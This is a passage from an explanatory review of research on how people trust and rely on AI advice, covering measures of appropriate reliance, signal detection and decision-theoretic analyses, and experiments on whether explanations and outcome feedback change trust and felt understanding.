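# Trust in AI decisions: how understanding an AI affects reliance on its correct and incorrect outputs

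## What is the difference between trusting an AI and relying on it well?

Research on trust in AI decisions studies whether people follow advice from artificial intelligence (AI), and whether they follow it when it is right. The advice may be a diagnosis, a credit assessment, a forecast that a student will drop out of university, or a chatbot's answer. A person makes the final decision. The subject grew out of engineering research on how operators use autopilots and industrial controllers, and psychological research on how a "judge" uses the opinion of an "advisor". Experiments with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

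Suppose a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and sees no pneumonia. A program trained on earlier X-rays labels the same image as pneumonia and highlights a patch of the left lung. The doctor must decide whether to treat the patient or send him home. In everyday speech, people call most of what happens next "trust", but researchers need several words for it.

Trust is an attitude, the doctor's willingness to depend on the program's label even though the patient could come to harm if the label is wrong. Reliance is the behaviour of following the label, whatever she feels about it. The program has actual trustworthiness if it deserves trust, for instance because it is right about most X-rays of this kind. Perceived trustworthiness is the doctor's estimate of that property from the cues she has, such as the program's reputation or the errors she remembers.

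The coloured patch is an explanation, meaning information that comes with an output about why the AI produced it. After seeing the patch, the doctor may feel that she understands how the program decides, and her own rating of this is called felt understanding. Actual understanding is what she can show on a test, for example by predicting how the program will label the next image, or which image it will get wrong. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, makes a similar distinction. It defines an explanation as something the machine produces, interpretation as the user's mental processing of it, and understanding as the resulting mental model (a person's internal picture of how a system works and when it fails). A doctor can misread a good explanation, or read it correctly and still form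 the wrong mental model of the program.

### An attitude and an action

The distinction between trust and reliance comes mostly from John Lee and Katrina See's review *Trust in automation: Designing for appropriate reliance* (2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other writers had treated trust as a belief, an intention or the act of depending itself. Lee and See related these using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour.

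People do not always rely on an AI they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or judge that doing so would take more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since a doctor who trusts a program may trust her own judgment more. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the opposite case of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

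Lee and See worried about people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See used the established terms "misuse" and "disuse" for these failures and treated both as inappropriate reliance, but, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, they never explicitly defined appropriate reliance. Later researchers settled on a definition for single decisions, in which appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Since the advice can be correct or incorrect and a person can follow or reject it, each decision has four possible outcomes.

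| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is incorrect** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

If the patient has pneumonia and the doctor sends him home, she has underrelied on the program. If he doesn't have pneumonia but she treats him for it because of the label, she has overrelied on it.

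Lee and See also use three terms to describe how trust can be off target: calibration, specificity and resolution. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function of the system, as when the doctor trusts the program's labels but not its coloured patches. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust follows differences in capability. A doctor has poor resolution if she has the same moderate confidence in a program's labels for adults and infants when it is right for 95% of adults and 60% of infants. Her trust may be about right on average but not help her decide which label to doubt. Discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, is the same idea applied to individual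 cases.

The four outcomes apply only when there is a right answer. A diagnosis is right or wrong, even if nobody finds out which until later. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no right answer. A chatbot's draft of a difficult letter can also be good for one reader and poor for another. Researchers have measured appropriate reliance almost entirely on tasks with known right answers.

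### Where theory of mind comes in

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge, goals and other mental states to someone else and to predict their behaviour from them. Psychologists test for it with stories about false beliefs. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. Most three-year-olds answer "in the box", because that is where the marble is.

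This capacity, or something like it, plays a part in AI advice in three ways. First, people may attribute a mind to the AI. A doctor may think of the program as having noticed something or as being sure, and this can affect her trust whether or not the program has any mental states. Second, people try to predict the AI. The doctor may have learnt that the program does badly on images from portable machines, which requires a good mental model of the program but not a belief that it has a mind. Third, the AI may model the person. A system could estimate that the doctor has not seen last year's scan, and so holds a false belief about how long the patch has been there, and then display that scan along with its label.

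The last two are closer to the false-belief test than the first is, because both require one party to represent what another party gets wrong or lacks. A person must do the same to decide whether they should accept a particular piece of advice.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers measure attitudes such as trust with questionnaires, which typically ask people to rate on a five-point scale how reliable or competent they found a system. They can measure reliance by observing whether a person's final decision matches the system's advice. The evidence is against using people's ratings to predict their behaviour.

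In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. Each used the records of 15 students to judge who would graduate and who would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of them. On a questionnaire afterward, participants' trust ratings correlated with how often they had agreed with the AI at only r = .25, which means trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. People who knew little about the subject reported less trust than the others but followed the advice about as often. The link was stronger in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where people's ratings of their own reliance on a system correlated with following its recommendations at r = .425, or about 18% of the variation.

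Trust and reliance are therefore related, but neither can stand in for the other. The student experiment had no real stakes, and participants didn't learn during the task whether their decisions were right, which may have weakened the connection between what they felt and what they did. But even a perfect correlation wouldn't settle the more important question of whether people relied on the AI well, because they could be agreeing with its mistakes.

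Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance because a person can reach the same answer as the AI independently. If the doctor had already seen pneumonia on the X-ray before the program found it, her diagnosis would match the advice even though she didn't rely on it. In the student experiment, participants accepted the AI's suggestion 73% of the time, but most of this apparent reliance came from cases where they and the AI reached the same answer separately. About half of the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, and when it contradicted their answer, they switched only 35% of the time.

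Schemmer and colleagues therefore require a first decision in every case. The person answers, sees the advice and answers again. They set aside all the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell from those whose judgement the person was following. The remaining cases yield two ratios:

*Relative AI reliance* = cases in which the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

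*Relative self-reliance* = cases in which the person kept their own correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the doctor and the program disagree about 50 X-rays. Her first reading was wrong in 30 of them, and she switches in 18, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. Her first reading was right in the other 20, and she keeps it in 15, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. She switches 23 times in total. A colleague who also switches 23 times might do so in 8 of the 30 cases where he should and 15 of the 20 where he should not, which gives him 27% and 25%. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports the two ratios alongside the "switch fraction", which measures only how often people switch. It would be the same for both doctors, even though she uses advice rather well and he uses it terribly.

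There is also an ethical reason to record the first decision. Schemmer and colleagues see a major difference between an AI leading a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis and a doctor missing a cancer she would have missed anyway. A table that shows only the advice and the final answer classifies both cases as overreliance.

Asking participants for a first answer can change the behaviour under study. In the student experiment, those who had to answer first accepted more incorrect advice than those who saw the AI's suggestion at once. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found the reverse, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the task. The ratios also rest on few cases. With 15 students, four AI errors and participants who were right 67% of the time on their own, a typical participant would be right while the AI was wrong in fewer than three cases, if participants'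 errors were unrelated to the AI's. One careless click would then move the second ratio by a third or more.

A person can tell an AI's correct outputs from its incorrect ones only if its errors have a pattern. If the errors are random and nothing in the case signals them, Schemmer and colleagues accept that it is sensible to always follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. Their ratios are meant for situations where a person with enough skill could predict some of the errors.

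Researchers have not settled on a single measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured it objectively. Ten used the plain four outcomes, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology pushes people's decisions in a beneficial or harmful direction. The three approaches use different terms for the same behavior. When a person is first wrong, receives correct advice and switches, they call this "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance" respectively, as a comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also shows. Raees and Papangelis themselves use two definitions of overreliance. Their main text defines it as accepting incorrect advice,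 while the formula in their appendix counts only cases in which the advice turned a correct first answer into an incorrect final one.

Of the attempts to improve reliance in the 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis classed seven as helpful, five as harmful and six as having no clear effect. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in how the experiments measured reliance. The evidence also has limits that a better formula for measuring reliance can't fix. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen measured overreliance (accepting incorrect outputs), while eight measured underreliance (rejecting correct ones).

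### Discrimination and readiness to accept

If a person becomes more willing to accept any advice, their relative AI reliance will rise and their relative self-reliance will fall, even if they are no better or worse at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people detect a faint tone or a tumour on a scan, separates willingness to accept advice from the ability to judge it.

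Think of each piece of advice as giving the person some impression of how sound it is. Correct advice gives a stronger impression on average, but the impressions overlap, so that some incorrect advice looks convincing and some correct advice looks odd. The person sets a cut-off and accepts whatever lies above it. Two numbers then describe the person. One is the distance between the average impression from correct advice and the average impression from incorrect advice, which measures discrimination. The other is the position of the cut-off, called the criterion, which measures general readiness to accept. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the distance is

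d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of incorrect advice accepted)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.99 for 84%, about 0.50 for 69% and about −0.50 for 31%. A person who accepts correct and incorrect advice equally often has a d′ of zero.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases. User A accepts 84% of the correct advice and 50% of the incorrect advice. User B is warier and accepts 69% and 31%. Their d′ values are about the same, at 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 for A and 0.496 + 0.496 ≈ 0.99 for B. The two users are equally good at telling right advice from wrong and differ only in the criterion.

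A gets more right answers than B. In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so A gets 67.2 right by accepting correct advice (84% of 80) and 10 by rejecting incorrect advice (half of 20), for a total of 77.2. B gets 55.2 + 13.8 = 69. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would get 80.

| Right answers out of 100 | User A | User B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
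| AI is right in 80 cases | 77.2 | 69 | 80 |
| AI is right in 50 cases | 67 | 69 | 50 |

The order changes with a worse AI. If the AI is right in only 50 cases, A gets 67 right, B gets 69 and blind acceptance gets 50. If more trust makes people readier to accept the AI's outputs, it can therefore help or harm, depending on how good the AI is, even when discrimination stays the same. A design that makes people more trusting moves them from B towards A, and a warning that makes them less trusting moves them back, unless the design or warning also changes how well they can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Experimenters can use d′ to find out whether a warning has changed this discrimination or only people's readiness to accept.

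When the AI is right 80 times in 100, a person with a discrimination (d′) of 0.99 can do only slightly better than someone who accepts all its advice. The best cut-off for that person accepts about 97% of the correct advice and 82% of the incorrect advice, which yields about 81 right answers instead of 80. With a d′ of 2, the best cut-off yields about 89. When the AI is good, a person needs rather sharp discrimination before their judgement adds much.

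If an AI is usually right, a single score for appropriate reliance can rise just because people follow its advice more often, whether or not the advice is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The higher score is therefore not evidence that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and the paper warns against reading it that way.

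### The objection from hindsight

All of these measures classify a decision by its outcome. Suppose the doctor knows that the program is wrong about most blurred images, so she rejects its label of pneumonia on a blurred image. The patient turns out to have pneumonia. In the four-outcome table, this is underreliance. Yet she decided well given what she knew, and the same decision would probably be right next time. Schemmer and colleagues cite an older view in automation research that avoids this problem. On that view, if a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, it is appropriate to always rely on the machine, including in the one case in a hundred where it fails.

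Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that outcome labels lead to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. Yet when researchers sort the errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting incorrect advice, which suggests that people should have relied on it less. The example above shows how both can seem true. At the best possible cut-off, the person makes about 19 errors, about 16 of them by accepting incorrect advice. An observer would conclude that the person relied on the AI too much, even though accepting less of its advice would only make the person's results worse.

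The labels are also all-or-nothing, so they don't show how serious an error is. Following the AI when the person had far better grounds for their own answer is much worse than following it when both were about equally likely to be right, but each counts as one error.

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, correctly judges whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and chooses accordingly. The ideal decision-maker cannot foresee outcomes, so it will sometimes be wrong too.

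In an invented example, a doctor and a program disagree about 100 X-rays, and one of them is right each time. The program is right on 54 of the 60 sharp images and 12 of the 40 blurred ones.

- Always following the program gives 66 correct diagnoses, and always following the doctor's own reading gives 34. The better of these, 66, is the baseline.
- The ideal policy follows the program on the sharp images and the doctor on the blurred ones. It gives 54 + 28 = 82 correct diagnoses, the benchmark. Good use of both sources is thus worth 16 diagnoses.
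- The doctor actually follows the program on 50 of the sharp images and 20 of the blurred ones, and within each group she picks no better than chance. She can expect 66 correct diagnoses, no more than if she had always obeyed.

The doctor followed the program 70 times, while the ideal policy follows it 60 times. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 70 times would do so on all the sharp images and ten blurred ones, and would make 78 correct diagnoses. The drop from the ideal policy's 82 to 78 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the program too often. The drop from 78 to the doctor's 66 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong images. The reliance loss is a quarter of her total loss of 16 diagnoses, and the discrimination loss is the rest.

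The ideal policy in this example accepts 6 incorrect labels and rejects 12 correct ones. Judged by outcome, all 18 decisions are failures of reliance, although no policy based on the same information does better.

An ideal decision-maker's conclusions are hard to calculate when every case is a different piece of text. The calculation requires knowing how often the AI is right in cases like the one being judged, but the data contain no others like it. If each case is taken by itself, the ideal decision-maker is given the outcome in advance, so the benchmark again relies on hindsight and the discrimination loss is overestimated. Guo and colleagues treat this estimate as an upper bound. They obtained a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and they report that their conclusions held with either bound.

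Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, where people had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the human answers. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone. Another, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the admission test for American law schools and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations brought no improvement because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations might do more good if they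 helped people see where an AI is likely to succeed or fail, instead of describing only how it decides.

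## Do people trust AI more when they understand its decisions?

Designers often explain an AI's decisions because they expect people to trust a system more once they understand how it works. Experiments partly support this. People who feel they understand an AI tend to say they are more willing to use it, and a brief explanation can increase both that feeling and their willingness. The effect on whether people follow the AI's advice is smaller and less certain, and seeing how often the AI is right seems to increase trust more than an explanation does.

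### Preferring a person to a program

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared people with a recommender system, a program that predicts what someone will like. Both had to predict which jokes a person would find funny, a task that ought to favour humans. The program did better than strangers, friends and family. One test used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to a *Forbes* article by Dina Gerdeman quoted in *It's No Joke*. The program picked the funniest jokes 61% of the time and the humans 57%.

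People were still averse to relying on the program. Yeomans and colleagues traced part of this aversion to a belief that a human recommender's process is easier to understand, and concluded that accuracy alone is not enough. The rest must have other sources, and some people may think computers shouldn't be involved in humour. A lead of four percentage points would also be hard to notice from a few jokes, so someone who prefers a friend's recommendation is not ignoring an obvious difference.

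If a feeling of not understanding holds people back, removing it should make them more willing to use the machine. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) tested this in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. In two of the experiments, participants considered a service in which either a doctor or an algorithm would check their skin for cancer. Some participants in each group also saw a brief visual explanation of the process. One diagram showed the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous moles, then classifying the mole as low or high risk.

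Participants rated how well they understood the process and how likely they would be to use the service, both on seven-point scales. The averages below are preliminary figures from when the team had reported four of the five experiments.

| | Doctor, no explanation | Algorithm, no explanation | Doctor, explained | Algorithm, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, one experiment | 5.31 | 4.20 | 5.79 | 5.71 |
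| Willingness to use, same experiment | 5.18 | 4.61 | 5.32 | 5.31 |
| Felt understanding, other experiment | 5.20 | 4.50 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| Willingness to use, same experiment | 5.73 | 4.66 | 6.07 | 5.49 |

In the first of these experiments, the explanation almost closed the 1.1-point gap in felt understanding, and the gap in willingness disappeared too. In the other, people who saw an explanation felt that they understood the doctor and the algorithm about equally well, but still preferred the doctor by about 0.6 points, roughly half the gap among people who saw no explanation. A lack of felt understanding therefore seems to be one reason people avoid medical algorithms, along with others that a diagram doesn't address. Part of the original gap in felt understanding arose because people overestimate how well they understand doctors.

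The diagram of the mole library contained no evidence that the algorithm is accurate, since an inaccurate algorithm could follow the same steps. People became more willing to use the service because they felt they knew how it worked, but using it more helps them only if it is accurate. Cadario and colleagues had reason to want people to use medical AI more, because it often outperforms human providers.

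They also ran a field study with Google advertisements for a real skin-cancer app, which Google displayed 14,013 times. One advertisement said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it does so by comparing their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. In the preliminary figures, 3.29% of people clicked on the first advertisement and 6.36% on the second. The study measured behaviour in a real market, but a click is free and leads only to a page in an app store, so it doesn't show whether anyone believed the app's assessment of a mole. The second advertisement may also have attracted more clicks because it was more specific, rather than because it helped people understand the algorithm.

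Wording can change behaviour even when every version is easy to understand. The American Marketing Association's *The Science Behind Recommended for You* (2019) describes two field studies on WeChat, the Chinese social media app, in which a publisher placed two recommended articles below each day's article. The label "People who like this article also like" drew more clicks than a label that pointed to similar articles or articles on the same subject. Both labels were easy to understand, but the first also indicated that other people had enjoyed the recommended articles, which is some evidence that they are good.

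Merely telling people that someone could understand the AI may be enough to increase their trust. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) had 320 people rate imaginary decision processes, one for planning meals and one for setting a prison sentence. They varied seven features of the process, including whether a person who examined the AI model could see exactly why it had made a decision. Participants gave higher trust ratings when told this was possible, although they never saw a model or an explanation. They also gave higher ratings when told that information would be available about how developers had trained and tested the model.

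Ashoori and Weisz could not show that a feeling of understanding caused the higher ratings. They asked two questions about that feeling, but people's answers to one barely matched their answers to the other. The two-question scale had a reliability of 0.11, where 1 is perfect, while every other scale exceeded 0.70, so they left the two-question scale out of the analysis.

### The average across 90 studies

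Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in a meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, and found an average correlation of r = 0.196 between an AI's explainability and people's trust in it (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.038). If both follow bell curves, someone whose AI is in the more explainable half has about a 56% chance of being in the more trusting half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

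Atf and Lewis call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract but weak elsewhere in the paper. On the scale they use, correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are weak. They also give the figure as 0.194 in places, a difference too small to matter.

The narrow interval describes only the precision of the estimated average. Results vary a good deal from study to study, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. The reported spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.095 in the underlying correlations, so in a new setting of the same kind, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to a little under 0.4. Across that range, explainability would account for between none and roughly 14% of the variation in trust. A hospital therefore can't learn much from the average about whether explanations will increase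 its doctors' trust.

The choice of studies matters too. Atf and Lewis searched computer science publications from 2017 to 2024 for the words "explainability" and "trust". This search would almost certainly miss the experiments on jokes and skin cancer, whose abstracts contain neither word. They then dropped studies that did not report the statistics they needed. This and other exclusions cut 1,305 search results to 90, of which 17 were mainly about data governance and ethics. A plot of the results was symmetrical, which they took as a sign that few studies with weak results had gone unpublished. But a symmetrical plot doesn't rule out weaker results in the studies they excluded for missing statistics.

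Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation of users. The average therefore probably combines what people said about an AI with how they behaved towards it, which were only loosely connected in the previous section's experiments. The average also doesn't separate studies in which researchers gave some people an explanation from those in which people rated how explainable a system seemed.

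Another reason not to expect a high correlation is that understanding a system can expose its faults. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who argue that a model people can inspect may cause distrust as easily as trust, because people can judge whether it deserves their trust. Suppose the doctor reading chest X-rays learns that the program's label depends heavily on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. She now understands the program better and should trust it less. If explanations worked as they should, they would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, and the average effect across both could be close to zero.

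### Whether understanding comes first

Understanding and trust would also be correlated if trust came first. Someone who trusts a chatbot uses it often, becomes familiar with it and comes to feel that she understands it. A person who likes a product may also rate it highly on everything, including trust and understanding.

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, most aged 20 to 30. Each person rated how far they agreed with statements about one AI system they had used. Rehman arranged the ratings in a chain, in which each predicted the next: how explainable people found the system, how well they felt they understood it, how much they trusted it, how strongly they believed they trusted it to the right degree, and how much they reported relying on it.

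The strength of each link is the number of standard deviations by which one rating differs when the previous one differs by one standard deviation. The links were 0.349, 0.388, 0.631 and 0.600. Multiplying them gives the strength of the whole chain:

0.349 × 0.388 × 0.631 × 0.600 ≈ 0.051

So people who found their system one standard deviation more explainable would report only about a twentieth of a standard deviation more reliance by this route. Even the direct correlation between felt understanding and reported reliance was 0.241, which means felt understanding accounted for about 6% of the variation in reliance. With each held constant while estimating the other, people's opinion of the system's accuracy predicted trust more strongly (0.492) than their felt understanding did (0.388).

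Rehman is clear that these results do not show what causes what. All the ratings came from one questionnaire that people filled in once. The correlations could be much the same if the chain ran the other way, from reliance to felt understanding. Participants also chose which system to rate, and people don't usually keep using systems they distrust.

Surveys like this may also exaggerate the connection. The correlation between explainability and trust was 0.527 in this survey, so explainability accounted for about 28% of the variation in trust, compared with 4% in the meta-analysis. One likely reason is that the same person gave both ratings, and people tend to answer consistently. Rehman's statistical check suggested that this was unlikely to explain the results but couldn't rule it out. Participants' familiarity with the systems they chose may also have contributed to the difference.

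The survey may help explain why studies disagree. People who found their AI system more explainable also felt that they understood it better, but this link was much stronger among people who knew more than average about AI (0.541) than among those who knew less than average (0.156). An explanation that makes sense to an engineer may do little to make most users even feel that they understand the system.

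The skin-cancer experiments are better evidence about cause because the researchers decided who would see an explanation. Apart from chance, the greater willingness among those people must be due to the explanation. It is less certain that the explanation worked by making people feel they understood more. They might also have trusted the service more because a tidy diagram made it look more professional.

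### Explanations and track records

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared explaining an AI's predictions to people with showing them whether the predictions had been right. In two experiments, a total of 1,511 people read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including each person's age and how attractive, sincere and intelligent the two had found each other. Participants predicted how likely each couple was to want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. The AI was right about 79% of the time on couples it had not seen in training, and participants earned a bonus of up to $5 for accurate predictions.

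Some participants saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI overall. Others saw a chart of the factors behind its prediction for each couple, and a third group saw no chart. In three of the six conditions, participants also learned after each final prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's prediction, using a ratio called the weight of advice:

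*Weight of advice* = (first prediction − final prediction) ÷ (first prediction − AI's prediction)

If a participant first gives a couple a 30% chance, the AI predicts 70% and the participant changes to 50%, the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction. The paper calls this weight "behavioural trust", but it measures reliance. The table gives the 95% interval for the effect of each kind of information, in standard deviations.

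| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.163 to 0.443 | 0.103 to 0.439 |
| Chart for the whole model | 0.009 to 0.289 | −0.078 to 0.257 |
| Chart for the single prediction | −0.004 to 0.273 | −0.030 to 0.304 |

Feedback increased reliance in both experiments. Ahn and colleagues concluded that explanations brought no robust improvement, because three of the four intervals for the charts include zero and the effect of the charts changed with the rule for excluding predictions. Explanations may still have had a small effect, since the midpoints of all four intervals are positive, at roughly 0.09 to 0.15, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for feedback.

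Feedback is direct evidence about whether an AI deserves trust. In this experiment the evidence was mostly favourable because the AI was good at the task. With a poor AI, feedback would probably have made people rely on it less. Feedback also made people react more strongly in both directions. The share of predictions that went beyond the AI's, for instance to 80% when the AI predicted 70%, rose from about 8% to 21%. The share that moved away from the AI's prediction rose from about 3% to 7%. People were especially likely to move away after following the AI on a couple where their own first prediction had been better. Feedback improved people's accuracy only slightly, and the second experiment did not confirm that improvement.

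Explanations worked for skin cancer but did little for speed dating, and two differences between the studies may explain why. In an exit survey, none of the people in the dating experiments reported trouble understanding the AI, including those who had seen no chart, whereas people considering the skin-cancer algorithm started with an average felt understanding of only 4.2 or 4.5 out of 7. Also, Cadario and colleagues asked people whether they would use a service they had never tried, while Ahn and colleagues observed what people did with advice already in front of them. Explanations may increase trust most when someone is deciding whether to try an unfamiliar system, and less once the person can see its answers. That would fit both results, although neither team compared the two stages.

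### Trust in machines that people don't understand

People often trust machines they don't understand, which suggests that trust doesn't depend on understanding. Few people can explain how a calculator finds a square root or how a phone plans a route across a city, but they rarely ask before using either.

This is a good objection to the idea that people must understand a machine before they will trust it, but a weaker one to the idea that understanding adds to trust, which is all that the experiments support. Most patients could not explain how a doctor tells a harmless mole from a cancerous one, but many feel that they could. Someone who trusts a calculator may likewise feel that he understands it well enough, because he knows what the answer means and has checked it on easy sums. These examples show that people can trust something without understanding it, but not whether they can trust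 it without feeling that they understand it.

Another reply is that a calculator needs no explanation because it has a long record of being right. A person using a skin-cancer app for the first time has no such record and might not find out for months whether its assessment was correct. The survey and the dating experiments both fit the idea that accuracy matters more to trust than understanding does. But if explanations mainly stood in for a missing record, they should have helped more in the dating experiments when people received no feedback. Ahn and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it, though the test was weak because the charts had little effect to begin with.

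People can also trust a machine because somebody else understands it. An airline passenger trusts an autopilot partly because engineers designed it and inspectors examined it. This may be why participants in the prison and meal-planning scenarios rated a model higher when someone could examine it, even though they didn't examine it themselves. Atf and Lewis describe a similar case from Vienna, where Cech and Wagner worked with residents on a tool for estimating personal carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed breakdown of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

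Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, compare trust in an AI to deference to an expert. A patient can reasonably accept a specialist's diagnosis without following the reasoning, because she has grounds to think the specialist is competent. Similarly, a person can defer to an AI because it is good at finding statistical patterns that bear on the question. On this view, people still need explanations that give them a reason to believe a particular answer.

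Dorsch and Moll draw on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020), in which people with no training in machine learning predicted other people's incomes with an AI's help. A plain sentence stating the AI's confidence helped them match their trust to its reliability more than a chart of the factors behind its prediction did. The researchers had taught participants to read the chart, but working out the AI's confidence from it meant adding up the positive and negative bars and noticing whether the total was close to zero. The chart showed how the AI had reached its answer but didn't give most people a usable reason to accept or reject it.

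A person who can't follow an AI's reasoning can't tell from a single answer whether its stated confidence is justified. At first, an AI that says it is 90% confident but is right only 60% of the time would seem as convincing as one that is right 90% of the time.

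## Do people who feel they understand an AI actually understand it?

Much of the evidence that understanding increases trust comes from people's ratings of their own understanding, which tend to be too high. People overestimate how well they know how things work, and they can feel they understand a decision after reading a text that contains no information about it. Even someone who understands an AI's explanation can be wrong about the AI, because the explanation may not describe what produced the output.

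### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied this. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, including zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Next, they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower than they had at first. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

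Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures far more accurately than their knowledge of how things work. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Peru finds out at once whether she can, but she can't easily tell whether her explanation of how a zip works is complete. People also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone to it.

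Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw tables of 16 loan applications, each with an AI's predicted risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The explanation started from 32%, the share of all loans in the data that had gone bad, and showed how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered that figure. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered it by 7 percentage points.

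These amounts, called Shapley values, add up exactly to the prediction for that applicant. But the facts can interact, so the same number of dependants may count for more or less for another applicant. Someone who has studied 16 applications may therefore mistake what she learnt about those cases for a general rule.

One group of 107 people took part online. Another 40 joined by video call with a moderator and skipped the stage that had no explanations. After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

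| Average felt understanding after | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| Seeing explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an account of how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the AI would predict. Guessing would get 1.86 right on average. The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85, only about one question better than guessing. Everyone had seen the explanations before the test, so the scores don't show how much of that small advantage came from them.

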